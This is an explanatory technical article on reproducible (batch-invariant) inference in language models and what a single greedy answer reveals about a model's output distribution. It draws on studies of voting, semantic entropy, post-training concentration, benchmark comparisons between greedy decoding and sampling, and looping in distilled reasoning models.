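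Anyone who runs an open model can now switch on repeatable arithmetic in vLLM or SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta, lists dozens of models that have passed its tests and warns that it may reduce speed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* recommends SGLang's version for training, testing and production, whereas a year earlier LMSYS had recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

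### What exact repetition makes possible

When a user reports a dangerous answer, an engineer may send the same prompt again to investigate. In the Feynman test, no output appeared in more than 7.8% of runs, so a second run had less than an 8% chance of reproducing the first exactly. A log would preserve the original answer, but to find out why the model wrote it, the engineer has to run the computation again, perhaps with one part of the prompt removed. If rounding also differs between runs, the engineer can't easily separate its effect from that of the edit.

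Kadadekar tested this by rerunning 55 cases in which batching had appeared to change a label. The change recurred in 22 of them with ordinary vLLM and in none with batch-invariant vLLM. The cases were already known to be sensitive to batching, so the result doesn't measure how often batching changes labels in ordinary use. But it does show that fixing the order of addition removes this source of changed refusals, at least in the three small models.

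An outside auditor with the prompt, seed and model could also regenerate an answer to check that the company's records are accurate. Fu and colleagues cite research that compares repeatable outputs to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model. However, the auditor would need a closely matching system. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only for the same model weights, hardware, software and number of GPUs sharing the model.

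Exact repetition also helps developers compare versions. If an engineer rewrites the program that schedules requests, the output should not change, so a single different token reveals a mistake. But after an update to the model, nearly every long answer will differ somewhere, and the developer has to compare how often each version succeeds or fails. Repeatable arithmetic still rules out the server's load as a cause of the difference.

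### Training on the policy that produced the data

One argument for deterministic inference comes from on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a grader gives each answer a reward and training makes high-reward answers more likely. This method needs the program that generates the answers and the program that trains on them to assign the same probability to every token.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the training and inference programs load the same weights but assign different probabilities to the same token, because they use different kernels and add numbers in different orders. As a result, training that is nominally on-policy is slightly off-policy. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks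 are used.

Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on mathematics problems with a model of about 8 billion parameters. The first ignored the mismatch between the training and generating programs, and its reward collapsed partway through. The second used importance weighting and stayed stable. This method multiplies each token's contribution by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program, so a token with probabilities of 0.22 and 0.20 counts 1.1 times. In the third, the company made the two programs agree bit for bit, and training was stable without any correction.

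Either exact agreement or importance weighting was therefore enough to prevent the collapse, but three runs on one task can't establish which is better in general. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists further remedies, such as recording which sub-networks processed each token and reusing that record in training, or replacing BF16 with a more precise 16-bit format. Keeping the hardware fully busy requires the two programs to run separately, so *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts the mismatch and looks for a training method that works despite it.

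The stronger argument for exact agreement may be that it makes failures easier to diagnose. If reward collapses, a researcher can immediately rule out the mismatch as the cause. LMSYS also made the training calculations repeatable, and two separate runs with Qwen3-8B then produced identical curves.

### Sampling can be repeatable too

Batch-invariant kernels do not require greedy decoding. They fix the probabilities, and the user can still sample from them. Users are therefore not limited to one fixed answer per prompt, which Joshi and colleagues object hides the rest of the distribution. According to vLLM's documentation, its example with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42 gives the same output regardless of the batch. SGLang's documentation likewise states that different seeds give diverse responses, while the same seed always gives the same one.

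LMSYS had to replace the standard sampling function to achieve this, because its results depended on the batch. The new function adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total:

$$v^* = \arg\max_v \left[\log p(v) + g_v\right], \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$$

Here $u_v$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program computes from the seed. The resulting values of $g_v$ follow a Gumbel distribution, so across many seeds the program picks each token with a frequency that matches its probability.

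On the season prompt, the log probabilities are −0.69 for "spring", −1.20 for "autumn", −1.90 for "summer" and −3.00 for "winter". If a seed adds 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.5 to these, the totals are −0.49, −0.10, −2.30 and −2.50, so "autumn" is chosen because it has the highest total.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this is enough to reproduce whole answers. If two runs have the same text so far and the same random state, identical arithmetic gives them identical probabilities, so they pick the same next token. Both runs then start the next step with the same text and random state, so they match to the end. Zhao and colleagues tested this on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer, and every token and probability matched at a temperature of 0.6.

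Repeatable arithmetic therefore doesn't remove any part of the distribution. It should make the distribution slightly more reproducible, because Fu and colleagues found that rounding also shifts the probabilities a sampler draws from.

The benefit to averages is probably small. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 competition problems in six BF16 setups, and the standard deviation of average accuracy was 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. They attribute most of this to limited precision. But with 480 answers, random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 2.3 points. Rounding may have changed which answers the model sampled without making it better or worse on average.

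Rounding noise is also not a useful substitute for sampling. At temperature 0, an alternative appears only if it is almost tied with the most likely token, so "autumn" would practically never appear in response to the season prompt. The eight answers containing "New York City" don't mean that the model gave that wording a probability of 0.8%. Removing this noise therefore hides nothing an observer could use to estimate the model's probabilities.

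### The objections that survive

Repeatable arithmetic doesn't correct a wrong greedy answer, and it can make an unstable score look reliable. The small reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues tested could get many different scores on the competition problems, depending on the hardware and batch size. A deterministic server would give the same one every time, but that score would be no more typical of the model than the others. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting error bars when there is enough computing power, and using FP32 when there is only enough for a single greedy run.

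The objection to judging a model by one answer also applies when that answer is sampled. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the user supplies another, so anyone who wants to learn about the distribution has to run the model again with a different seed for each extra answer.

Joshi and colleagues are also right that repeatable arithmetic slows systems down, although the newer methods weaken this objection for large jobs and for servers where few users need repeatability. *M-GATE* notes of its own tests that evaluators cannot control the batching and hardware behind a hosted model, so only the provider of a commercial service can make its answers repeatable.

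## How much one greedy answer says about the distribution

A server with repeatable arithmetic can return the same greedy answer every time, but that consistency doesn't show how often the model would give that answer when sampled. Someone who sees only the greedy answer has at least seen the model's usual answer if most samples agree with it, but has a wrong picture of the model if few do.

### When a vote must agree with greedy decoding

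When the whole answer is a single token, a majority vote over enough samples always settles on the greedy answer, whatever the temperature or top-p setting. To prove this, let a be the most likely token and b any other token, so that p(a) > p(b). Temperature raises both probabilities to the power 1/T and divides both by the same sum. Since 1/T is positive, the larger probability stays larger:

$$p(a) > p(b) \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}} > \frac{p(b)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

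Top-p sampling adds tokens to its set from most to least probable, starting with token a, so it never removes a. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, which keeps their order. By the law of large numbers, each token's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows, so a ends up with the most votes.

A vote over 100 plain samples on the season prompt would give "spring" about 50 votes and "autumn" about 30. The gap has a standard deviation of about 8.7 votes, so "autumn" would tie or beat "spring" only about 1% of the time. At T = 2 the two probabilities are closer, so the vote needs more samples, but it still converges on "spring".

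This limits what voting can do on classification tests, where Joshi and colleagues report gains from it. If the model writes only a one-token label, a vote over many samples gives the same label as greedy decoding. A lasting gain must have another source, such as reasoning written before the label or labels several tokens long.

The proof also assumes that different tokens count as different answers. Suppose a model gives "spring" a probability of 0.45, "autumn" 0.30 and "fall" 0.25. Greedy decoding returns "spring", but if an evaluator treats "autumn" and "fall" as the same answer, that answer is more likely, with a combined probability of 0.55.

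### When they differ

The same thing happens in longer answers when several openings lead to one result. In the earlier arithmetic example, "The" (0.40) led to a wrong number, while "First" (0.35) and "We" (0.25) both led to the right one, so greedy decoding failed but a vote over nine samples succeeded about 73% of the time.

The proof still holds for the first token, since "The" would win a vote on openings. But the vote is on final numbers, and the right number's total combines the votes from answers with two different openings.

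Sampling settings can make "The" more probable than its two rivals combined. Lowering the temperature increases the probability of "The" relative to each rival, and below about T = 0.38 it exceeds their total. Top-p sampling with p = 0.7 has the same effect because it removes "We".

| Sampling setting | Probability of "The" | One sample is right | Vote over nine is right | Vote over very many samples |
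|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | right |
| T = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.59 | right |
| T = 1/3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | wrong |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | wrong |

An evaluator who samples at T = 1/3 would therefore find that the vote matches the greedy answer, even though the model's own distribution gives the other answer more probability. Agreement between greedy decoding and a vote is better evidence about the model when the samples are drawn at close to T = 1.

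### The most probable text can be untypical

The most probable output can also look nothing like an ordinary sample. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads. But more than 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and their combined probability is about 8%, while the probability of 100 heads is less than 10⁻²². A greedy decoder would pick heads at every flip, and someone who saw only its output might conclude that the coin never lands tails.

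Holtzman and colleagues found a similar gap between greedy text and ordinary text. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 and counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding got stuck in 73.66% of passages, compared with 0.28% for human text and 0.22% for plain sampling. GPT-2 gave the tokens in its greedy texts a geometric mean probability of about 0.67, compared with about 0.08 for the tokens in human text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so natural text keeps returning to less predictable words.

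Greedy decoding may not be the only cause of the loops. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between loops and repetition in the training data. They greatly reduced the loops by making the model pay less attention to repeated words during training. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which covers models that read text from images, also argues that decoding alone does not explain the loops. A better-trained model might loop much less under greedy decoding, but its greedy text could still be very untypical of the text it produces when sampled.

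Translation allows less freedom than storytelling, so one might expect the most probable translation to be fairly common among samples. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, tested this with small models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence and compared them with the output of beam search, a more thorough method than greedy decoding.

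| | Sentences held out from the training data, all languages | Test sentences, German | Test sentences, Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all probability that the 1,000 samples covered | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences whose beam-search translation was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |
| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples were different | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |

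For most of the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, 1,000 random samples did not include the beam-search translation. The empty translation, which exact search often finds to be the most probable output, appeared for at most a third of the sentences, and then only about once per 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is weak evidence of what a translation model has learned. Random samples were closer to human translations in length and word choice than beam-search outputs were.

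But beam search's translation, though untypical of the model, was usually better than a random sample. On the test sentences, beam search averaged 28.6 on METEOR, which measures similarity to a human translation, and a single random sample averaged 22.4. Beam search is therefore a better way to get one good translation than a single random draw, even though samples describe the model better.

Eikema and Aziz also drew 30 samples and chose the translation with the highest average similarity to the set, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It extends majority voting to texts that rarely match word for word. The method scored 28.8 on average, about the same as beam search, although beam search scored higher for German (37.1 against 34.4).

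Meister and colleagues designed a decoding policy to produce typical text, drawing on research suggesting that people avoid words that are either very predictable or very surprising. A token's information content is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely tokens have more of it. At each step, the policy builds a set of tokens, starting with those whose information content is closest to the average for that step, until the set reaches a chosen total probability.

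This policy can remove the most likely token, so the proof about one-token votes doesn't apply to it. On the season prompt, the average information content is 1.14, which is closer to the value for "autumn" (1.20) than to the value for "spring" (0.69). If the chosen total is 0.2, one of the settings that Meister and colleagues tested, the set contains only "autumn", so every sample and every vote returns "autumn" while greedy decoding returns "spring". Human raters gave stories written with this setting an average of 4.15, compared with 4.09 to 4.13 for the other sampling methods and 4.12 for human stories. The standard errors are 0.02, so this isn't a clear improvement, but it does show that dropping very likely tokens need not make a story worse.

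### How much spread remains after post-training

GPT-2 and the translation models had not gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training concentrates the distribution, which should make a greedy answer more representative. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens that a model chooses between at each step:

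$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right), \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here H_t is the entropy at position t, which is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The formula averages it over the N tokens of a text, and the researchers also average over many sampled texts. A branching factor of 1 means that one token has all the probability at every step, and 4 is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely tokens at every step. The season prompt has a branching factor of 2.7 after top-p sampling removes "winter".

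Yang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at T = 1 with p = 0.9, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. Post-training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. The reduction was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Two tokens with probabilities of about 95% and 5% give a branching factor of 1.2, so the greedy opening of such an answer is also the usual opening.

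The training stage that causes most of the drop varies between models. In one open series of models, the branching factor on story writing fell from 4.05 to 2.35 when the model learned to imitate example answers. Two methods that train on preferences between answers each lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17. A third method, which kept collecting preferences on the model's newest answers, preserved more variety. In OLMo-2, another open model, preference training had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter version (25.6%, against 14.9% for imitation), while imitation had the larger effect on the 7-billion version (42.3%, against 20.5% for preference training).

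Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training works partly by steering the model toward certain openings, such as "Sure", after which the base model would also have few options. To test this, they had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, with a small assistant model supplying a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped.

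The branching factor also tends to drop as a text gets longer, in base models as well as assistants, even if the prompt is a string of random characters. Unexpected information can raise it again. When a model partway through a plan was told that part of it had failed, its branching factor rose, though less in models with heavier post-training. A greedy answer may therefore be least representative of the distribution just after something has gone wrong.

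These results suggest that greedy answers misrepresent assistants less often than base models, but the branching factor can't show how often. It is an average over tokens, so it can be close to 1 even when one early token decides the answer. Suppose the arithmetic answers from the earlier example are 200 tokens long and the first token determines the rest. The branching factor is then only about 1.005, but 60% of samples still contradict the greedy answer.

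A model with a low branching factor can still produce many different texts. A constant branching factor of 1.2 over 200 tokens is equivalent to nearly 7 quadrillion equally likely texts. Many of them may differ only in wording, and the measure doesn't distinguish differences in wording from differences in meaning.

The size of the reduction also depends on the temperature. At T = 0.6, post-training lowered Llama-3-70B's branching factor on science questions only from 1.31 to 1.28. Yang and colleagues still found that the standard deviation of accuracy between single sampled answers fell from 27.8 to 16.4 points. They call the branching factor a strong predictor of this variation. But two reasoning models of different sizes both had a branching factor of 1.23, with standard deviations of 14.3 and 27.1 points, so model size matters too.

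In another experiment, they cut off answers from a small reasoning model after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new endings. Accuracy fell sharply, which they attribute to the model having committed to one line of reasoning. However, if the new endings are sampled from the same probabilities as the original ones, the complete answers have the same distribution as before, and average accuracy should not change. The drop must therefore come from something else in the set-up, such as different sampling settings or the choice of answers to cut.

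These figures come from older Llama and OLMo models and can't be carried over to current assistants. The drop from 4.05 to 2.17 in story writing shows that post-training leaves considerable choice in open-ended tasks.

### Detecting made-up answers from their spread

One greedy answer doesn't show the model's uncertainty, which Joshi and colleagues count among the main drawbacks of determinism. The best-known way to estimate it is semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a wider range of models and questions.

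The method starts by sampling several answers to a question, usually ten. A second program then puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

where p(c | x) is the probability of an answer with meaning c. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group can stand in for it. Ten differently worded answers that all mean Paris form one group and have a semantic entropy of zero. Ordinary entropy would count the different wordings as uncertainty.

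Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The semantic entropy is 0.67 if six of ten samples give one answer and four give the other, and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings.

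They tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, and scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. Asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and semantic entropy performed similarly across all sizes.

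This is good evidence that the spread of a model's answers contains useful information that the text of one answer doesn't. But the spread doesn't measure truth. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in all ten samples, and its semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not suited to such errors.

The grouping can also go wrong. Asked about the launch of a television service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The program treated these as different meanings and reported uncertainty. Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

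### What a single run can recover

At each step, greedy decoding picks the most probable token and discards the other probabilities, but the model still computes them. An engineer can record them during a single greedy run and use them without drawing any samples.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared greedy scores with average scores for language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9. For answer A, it gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8. For answer B, it gives 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 5. Greedy decoding gives both answers a 7, but the average score is 7.4 for A and 6.2 for B.

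A judge model's average score agreed with human preferences more often than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On one large test, using the average raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, and from 84.0% to 88.0% with GPT-4o. Most of this gain comes from breaking ties, since a tie counts as half right. Llama's most likely scores were tied for 35% of pairs, and the average picked the right winner in 69% of those. By this calculation, breaking ties adds about 6.7 of the 7.1 points for Llama and 3.7 of the 4 points for GPT-4o.

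The average was less useful when the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039, so the average and the most likely score were usually close. Llama's accuracy with the average dropped from 79.3% to 72.7%. Wang and colleagues explain that after the judge has written one line of reasoning, the score probabilities reflect only the uncertainty that remains within it. The same limitation applies to token probabilities read after any long greedy answer.

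For ordinary questions, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, propose measuring uncertainty by the negative natural logarithm of the greedy answer's probability, so a less probable answer gets a higher score. If the answer's tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.36 and a score of about 1.02.

They compared this with five methods that each used ten samples, including three versions of semantic entropy. The single greedy run had an average AUROC of 0.721, and the best sampling method had 0.707. The greedy run scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons, most consistently on short answers. But it scored lower in all three comparisons on the 70-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.1, the model in the test that most resembles a modern chatbot. When that model answered in full sentences, the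 greedy score was 0.562 and the best sampling score was 0.600.

Semantic entropy also did much worse here than in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. Its three versions scored between about 0.55 and 0.63 on full-sentence answers, compared with an average of 0.790 in the earlier tests. The two groups used different models, graders and question sets, although some questions came from the same sources. One greedy run can therefore compete with ten samples under some conditions, but these results don't establish which method is generally better.

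The probability of the greedy answer also doesn't show what the alternatives are. Suppose a model gives its greedy diagnosis a probability of 0.5. The other half might belong to a single rival diagnosis or to fifty different ones with 0.01 each. A doctor would want to know which, but an uncertainty score based only on the 0.5 would be the same in both cases.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden states (the numbers that pass between its layers) whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. Using the hidden states from one greedy answer, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It did only slightly worse when it used the state just before the first token of the answer. Much of the information about uncertainty is therefore present before the model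 writes anything.

To check that the classifier was responding to uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The classifier's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on such passages. On one set of medical questions, however, the classifier's high scores may partly come from recognising yes-or-no questions, which are easy to identify and tend to have low semantic entropy.

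Predicting semantic entropy is easier than predicting mistakes. The classifier identified wrong answers almost as well as the methods that use ten samples. It generalised better to new kinds of questions than classifiers trained directly on right and wrong answers, by an average of 2 to 11 AUROC points (on a scale of 100).

These classifiers avoid repeated sampling only after they have been trained. To train them, Kossen and colleagues had to sample ten answers to each question and measure its semantic entropy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still samples answers, but uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. Hidden states are available only to someone who runs the model, and token probabilities only where the provider releases them. A customer who receives only text can still sample several answers and count how many share a meaning, as Farquhar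 and colleagues did with GPT-4.

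## Whether greedy decoding does worse when each method gets one attempt

Most users read only one answer to each question. If greedy decoding hides ability, as Joshi and colleagues argue, a randomly sampled answer might be right more often than the greedy one. Their experiments don't test this, because they compare several samples with a single greedy answer. A fair test gives each method one attempt with the same model and prompt.

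For question i, let $q_i$ be the probability that one sampled answer is correct, and let $g_i$ be 1 if the greedy answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Over N questions, the advantage of greedy decoding is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i - q_i)$$

Researchers estimate $q_i$ by sampling many answers and taking the share that are correct. This doesn't give sampling extra attempts, because each answer is scored separately, without voting or picking the best one. More samples make the estimate more precise but don't raise the expected score, so any difference from greedy decoding comes from the randomness of sampling.

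The number of attempts also affects which temperature looks best. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that Mistral-7B tended to be more accurate on mathematics problems at low temperatures with few samples and at higher temperatures with many, so the best temperature for 128 answers may be a poor choice for a single answer.

For answers of a single token, there is a reason to expect greedy decoding to win. Suppose a model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that an option with probability 0.3 is right 30% of the time. Greedy decoding is then right with the probability of the likeliest option. A sample picks option v with probability $p(v)$, and that option is right with probability $p(v)$, so

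$$\sum_v p(v)^2 \;\le\; \max_v p(v)\sum_v p(v) \;=\; \max_v p(v)$$

If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and these match each option's chance of being right, greedy decoding is right 50% of the time and a single sample is right 36.5% of the time. This argument doesn't carry over to long answers, where choosing the most likely token at each step can produce an unlikely answer. In the earlier arithmetic example, A was −0.6 when "The" led to the wrong number and +0.6 when it led to the right one.

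### Chat models of 2024

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, made the one-attempt comparison on seven benchmarks. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with plain sampling, at temperature 1 and without a top-p cut-off. Six of the benchmarks covered all seven models, and their scores give these averages:

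| Benchmark | Task | Average advantage of greedy decoding (points) | Models that scored higher with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 15.8 | 7 of 7 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult technical requests | 3.9 | 6 of 7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.8 | 7 of 7 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice questions | 0.9 | 6 of 7 |
| MixEval | Questions with short answers | 0.7 | 5 of 7 |
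| AlpacaEval 2 | General requests, half of them for information | −0.4 | 1 of 7 |

Greedy decoding did better than sampling in 32 of the 42 comparisons and worse in nine, and the two tied in one. One of the 32 is doubtful because Song and colleagues give Qwen2-7B's greedy score on MMLU-Redux as 64.4 in one table and 61.0 in another. The lower figure would put sampling slightly ahead.

Some of the gaps are too small to matter. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo scored 84.5 with greedy decoding and averaged 83.8 with sampling. Its sampled runs had a standard deviation of 0.77, so many of them must have done as well as the greedy run. The gap for Llama-3-8B on HumanEval is far too large to be due to chance. It scored 58.5 with greedy decoding and averaged 31.8 with sampling. The best and worst of its 128 sampled runs were 18.3 points apart, so even the best can't have scored above 50.1.

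The main exception was AlpacaEval, where sampling did slightly better for every model but Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B also did better with sampling on MMLU-Redux, by 50.7 to 47.8. Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval differs because its requests are easier and more of them are for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard involves programming. Results on their seventh benchmark, WildBench, partly support this. Llama-3-8B scored 24.1 on programming requests with greedy decoding and 16.0 with sampling, but about 42 on creative requests with either. But Qwen2-7B scored eight points lower with sampling even on creative requests, so the kind of task can't be the whole explanation.

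Further training on human preferences, which Song and colleagues call alignment, reduced the variation between sampled runs. They compared Llama-3-8B with versions of it that other researchers had trained by methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The standard deviation fell on AlpacaEval, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that post-training concentrates the distribution. Model size had no such consistent effect. On GSM8K, Qwen2 scored lower with sampling than with greedy decoding by 17.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 26.6 at 1.5 billion and 11.5 at 7 billion.

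These results are evidence against the claim that a greedy test hides ability, at least for a user who gets one answer. Qwen2-7B scores 83.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, but a user who sampled one answer at temperature 1 would get a right answer only 72.0% of the time.

Song and colleagues illustrate that gap with a question about a boy whose parents have paid $60 for ten karate classes and won't sign him up again if each class he attends ends up costing more than $10. The question is how many classes he can miss, and the correct answer is four. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was 4, but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that sampling can harm reasoning. However, the greedy answer was reached by faulty working, which divides $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracts 6 from the ten classes. The correct method divides $60 by $10 to find that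 the boy has to attend six classes. Both methods produce a six only because the number of classes and the price limit are both ten. Joshi and colleagues would call this a brittle success, and the samples give a fairer picture of the model here than the greedy answer.

### Why sampling hurts exact tasks

Plain sampling at temperature 1 is at a severe disadvantage when an answer must be exact, because one bad draw can ruin it. Suppose a program requires 20 decisions, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.95 at each. Greedy decoding gets all 20 right, while a single sample does so with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. At temperature 0.5, the right token's probability rises to 0.997 and the chance of a correct program to about 95%, so a moderate temperature prevents most of the failures. With only five decisions, sampling at temperature 1 would succeed 77% of the time.

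Greedy decoding does worse if the model gives a wrong token the highest probability at any of these points. If one of the 20 right tokens has a probability of 0.45 and a wrong token has 0.55, greedy decoding always fails, while a sample at temperature 1 succeeds about 17% of the time.

*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) measured a loss of this kind with Phi-4, a Microsoft model, which had to convert nested expressions into text and back. Its accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at T = 0.4 and 13.9% at T = 1. Accuracy fell from 34.6% to 12.7% for expressions nested five levels deep, but stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature for expressions nested two levels deep. The standard deviation between seeds was below 1.5 points, so the overall drop isn't due to chance.

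Part of the loss may come from malformed output rather than worse reasoning. The share of Phi-4's outputs that passed an initial check fell from 89.6% to 70.5% over the same range. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) separates the two effects by taking only the sampled answers that a strict program can read and comparing their accuracy with greedy accuracy on the same questions. Without such a check, a test can count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure to solve the problem.

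The same study also compared applying top-p (or a similar cut-off called min-p) before and after temperature. The order changed accuracy by at most 4 points on seven models at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the order can't matter there and any difference is due to chance.

Temperature matters much less on multiple-choice tests. Song and colleagues found that it had little effect on MMLU, and they cite earlier work that found no significant difference between temperatures of 0 and 1 on such questions. At T = 1.5, Llama-3-8B struggled with the mathematics and programming problems but still did fairly well on open-ended requests. A request for advice has many acceptable answers, so an unusual word early on seldom spoils the rest of the response.

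### Reasoning models that loop

The comparison is different for models that reason at length before answering, because greedy decoding can make them repeat the same text in a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. They collected 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 units of text appeared at least 20 times.

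Every model looped at low temperatures. Several were distilled, meaning that a small "student" model was trained on the answers of a larger "teacher". The teacher of the OpenThinker3 models was QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Model and problems | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
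| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion, 20 easiest problems | 13% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion, 20 hardest problems | 51% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

If none of the looping answers reached a result, the smallest DeepSeek model could not have scored above 24% with greedy decoding. For every model, looping became rarer as the temperature rose, and eventually it largely disappeared. The versions of Qwen and Phi-4 without long reasoning looped very little even at temperature 0, which may be why the 2024 comparison showed no sign of the problem.

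Greedy decoding alone doesn't explain these rates, since the teacher and the student used the same decoding policy and the student looped more than seven times as often. A student that learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of the looping and that greedy decoding amplifies its effects.

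They propose two ways in which this happens. One begins at a point where the next useful step is hard to learn, but an easy step, such as restating a known fact, leads back to where the model was. Suppose the training examples take the easy step with probability p and the useful step with probability 1 − p, and the useful step is a different one of n actions depending on the context. A student that can't tell the contexts apart has to give the same probabilities every time. Let these be $r_0$ for the easy step and $r_1$ to $r_n$ for the others. Training maximises

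$$p\log r_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1-p}{n}\log r_i$$

This is largest when each probability equals the overall frequency of its action, so $r_0 = p$ and every other $r_i = (1-p)/n$. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher gives the useful step a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding from the teacher would always take it. The student spreads the 0.7 over five candidates at 0.14 each and leaves the easy step at 0.3. Greedy decoding from the student therefore takes the easy step, returns to the same point and takes it again. Three candidates would be enough to cause this.

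Sampling at temperature 1 escapes the loop quickly, because the chance of taking the easy step ten times in a row is $0.3^{10}$, about six in a million. But when it does move on, it picks the useful step only one time in five, because randomness doesn't give the model the knowledge it lacks.

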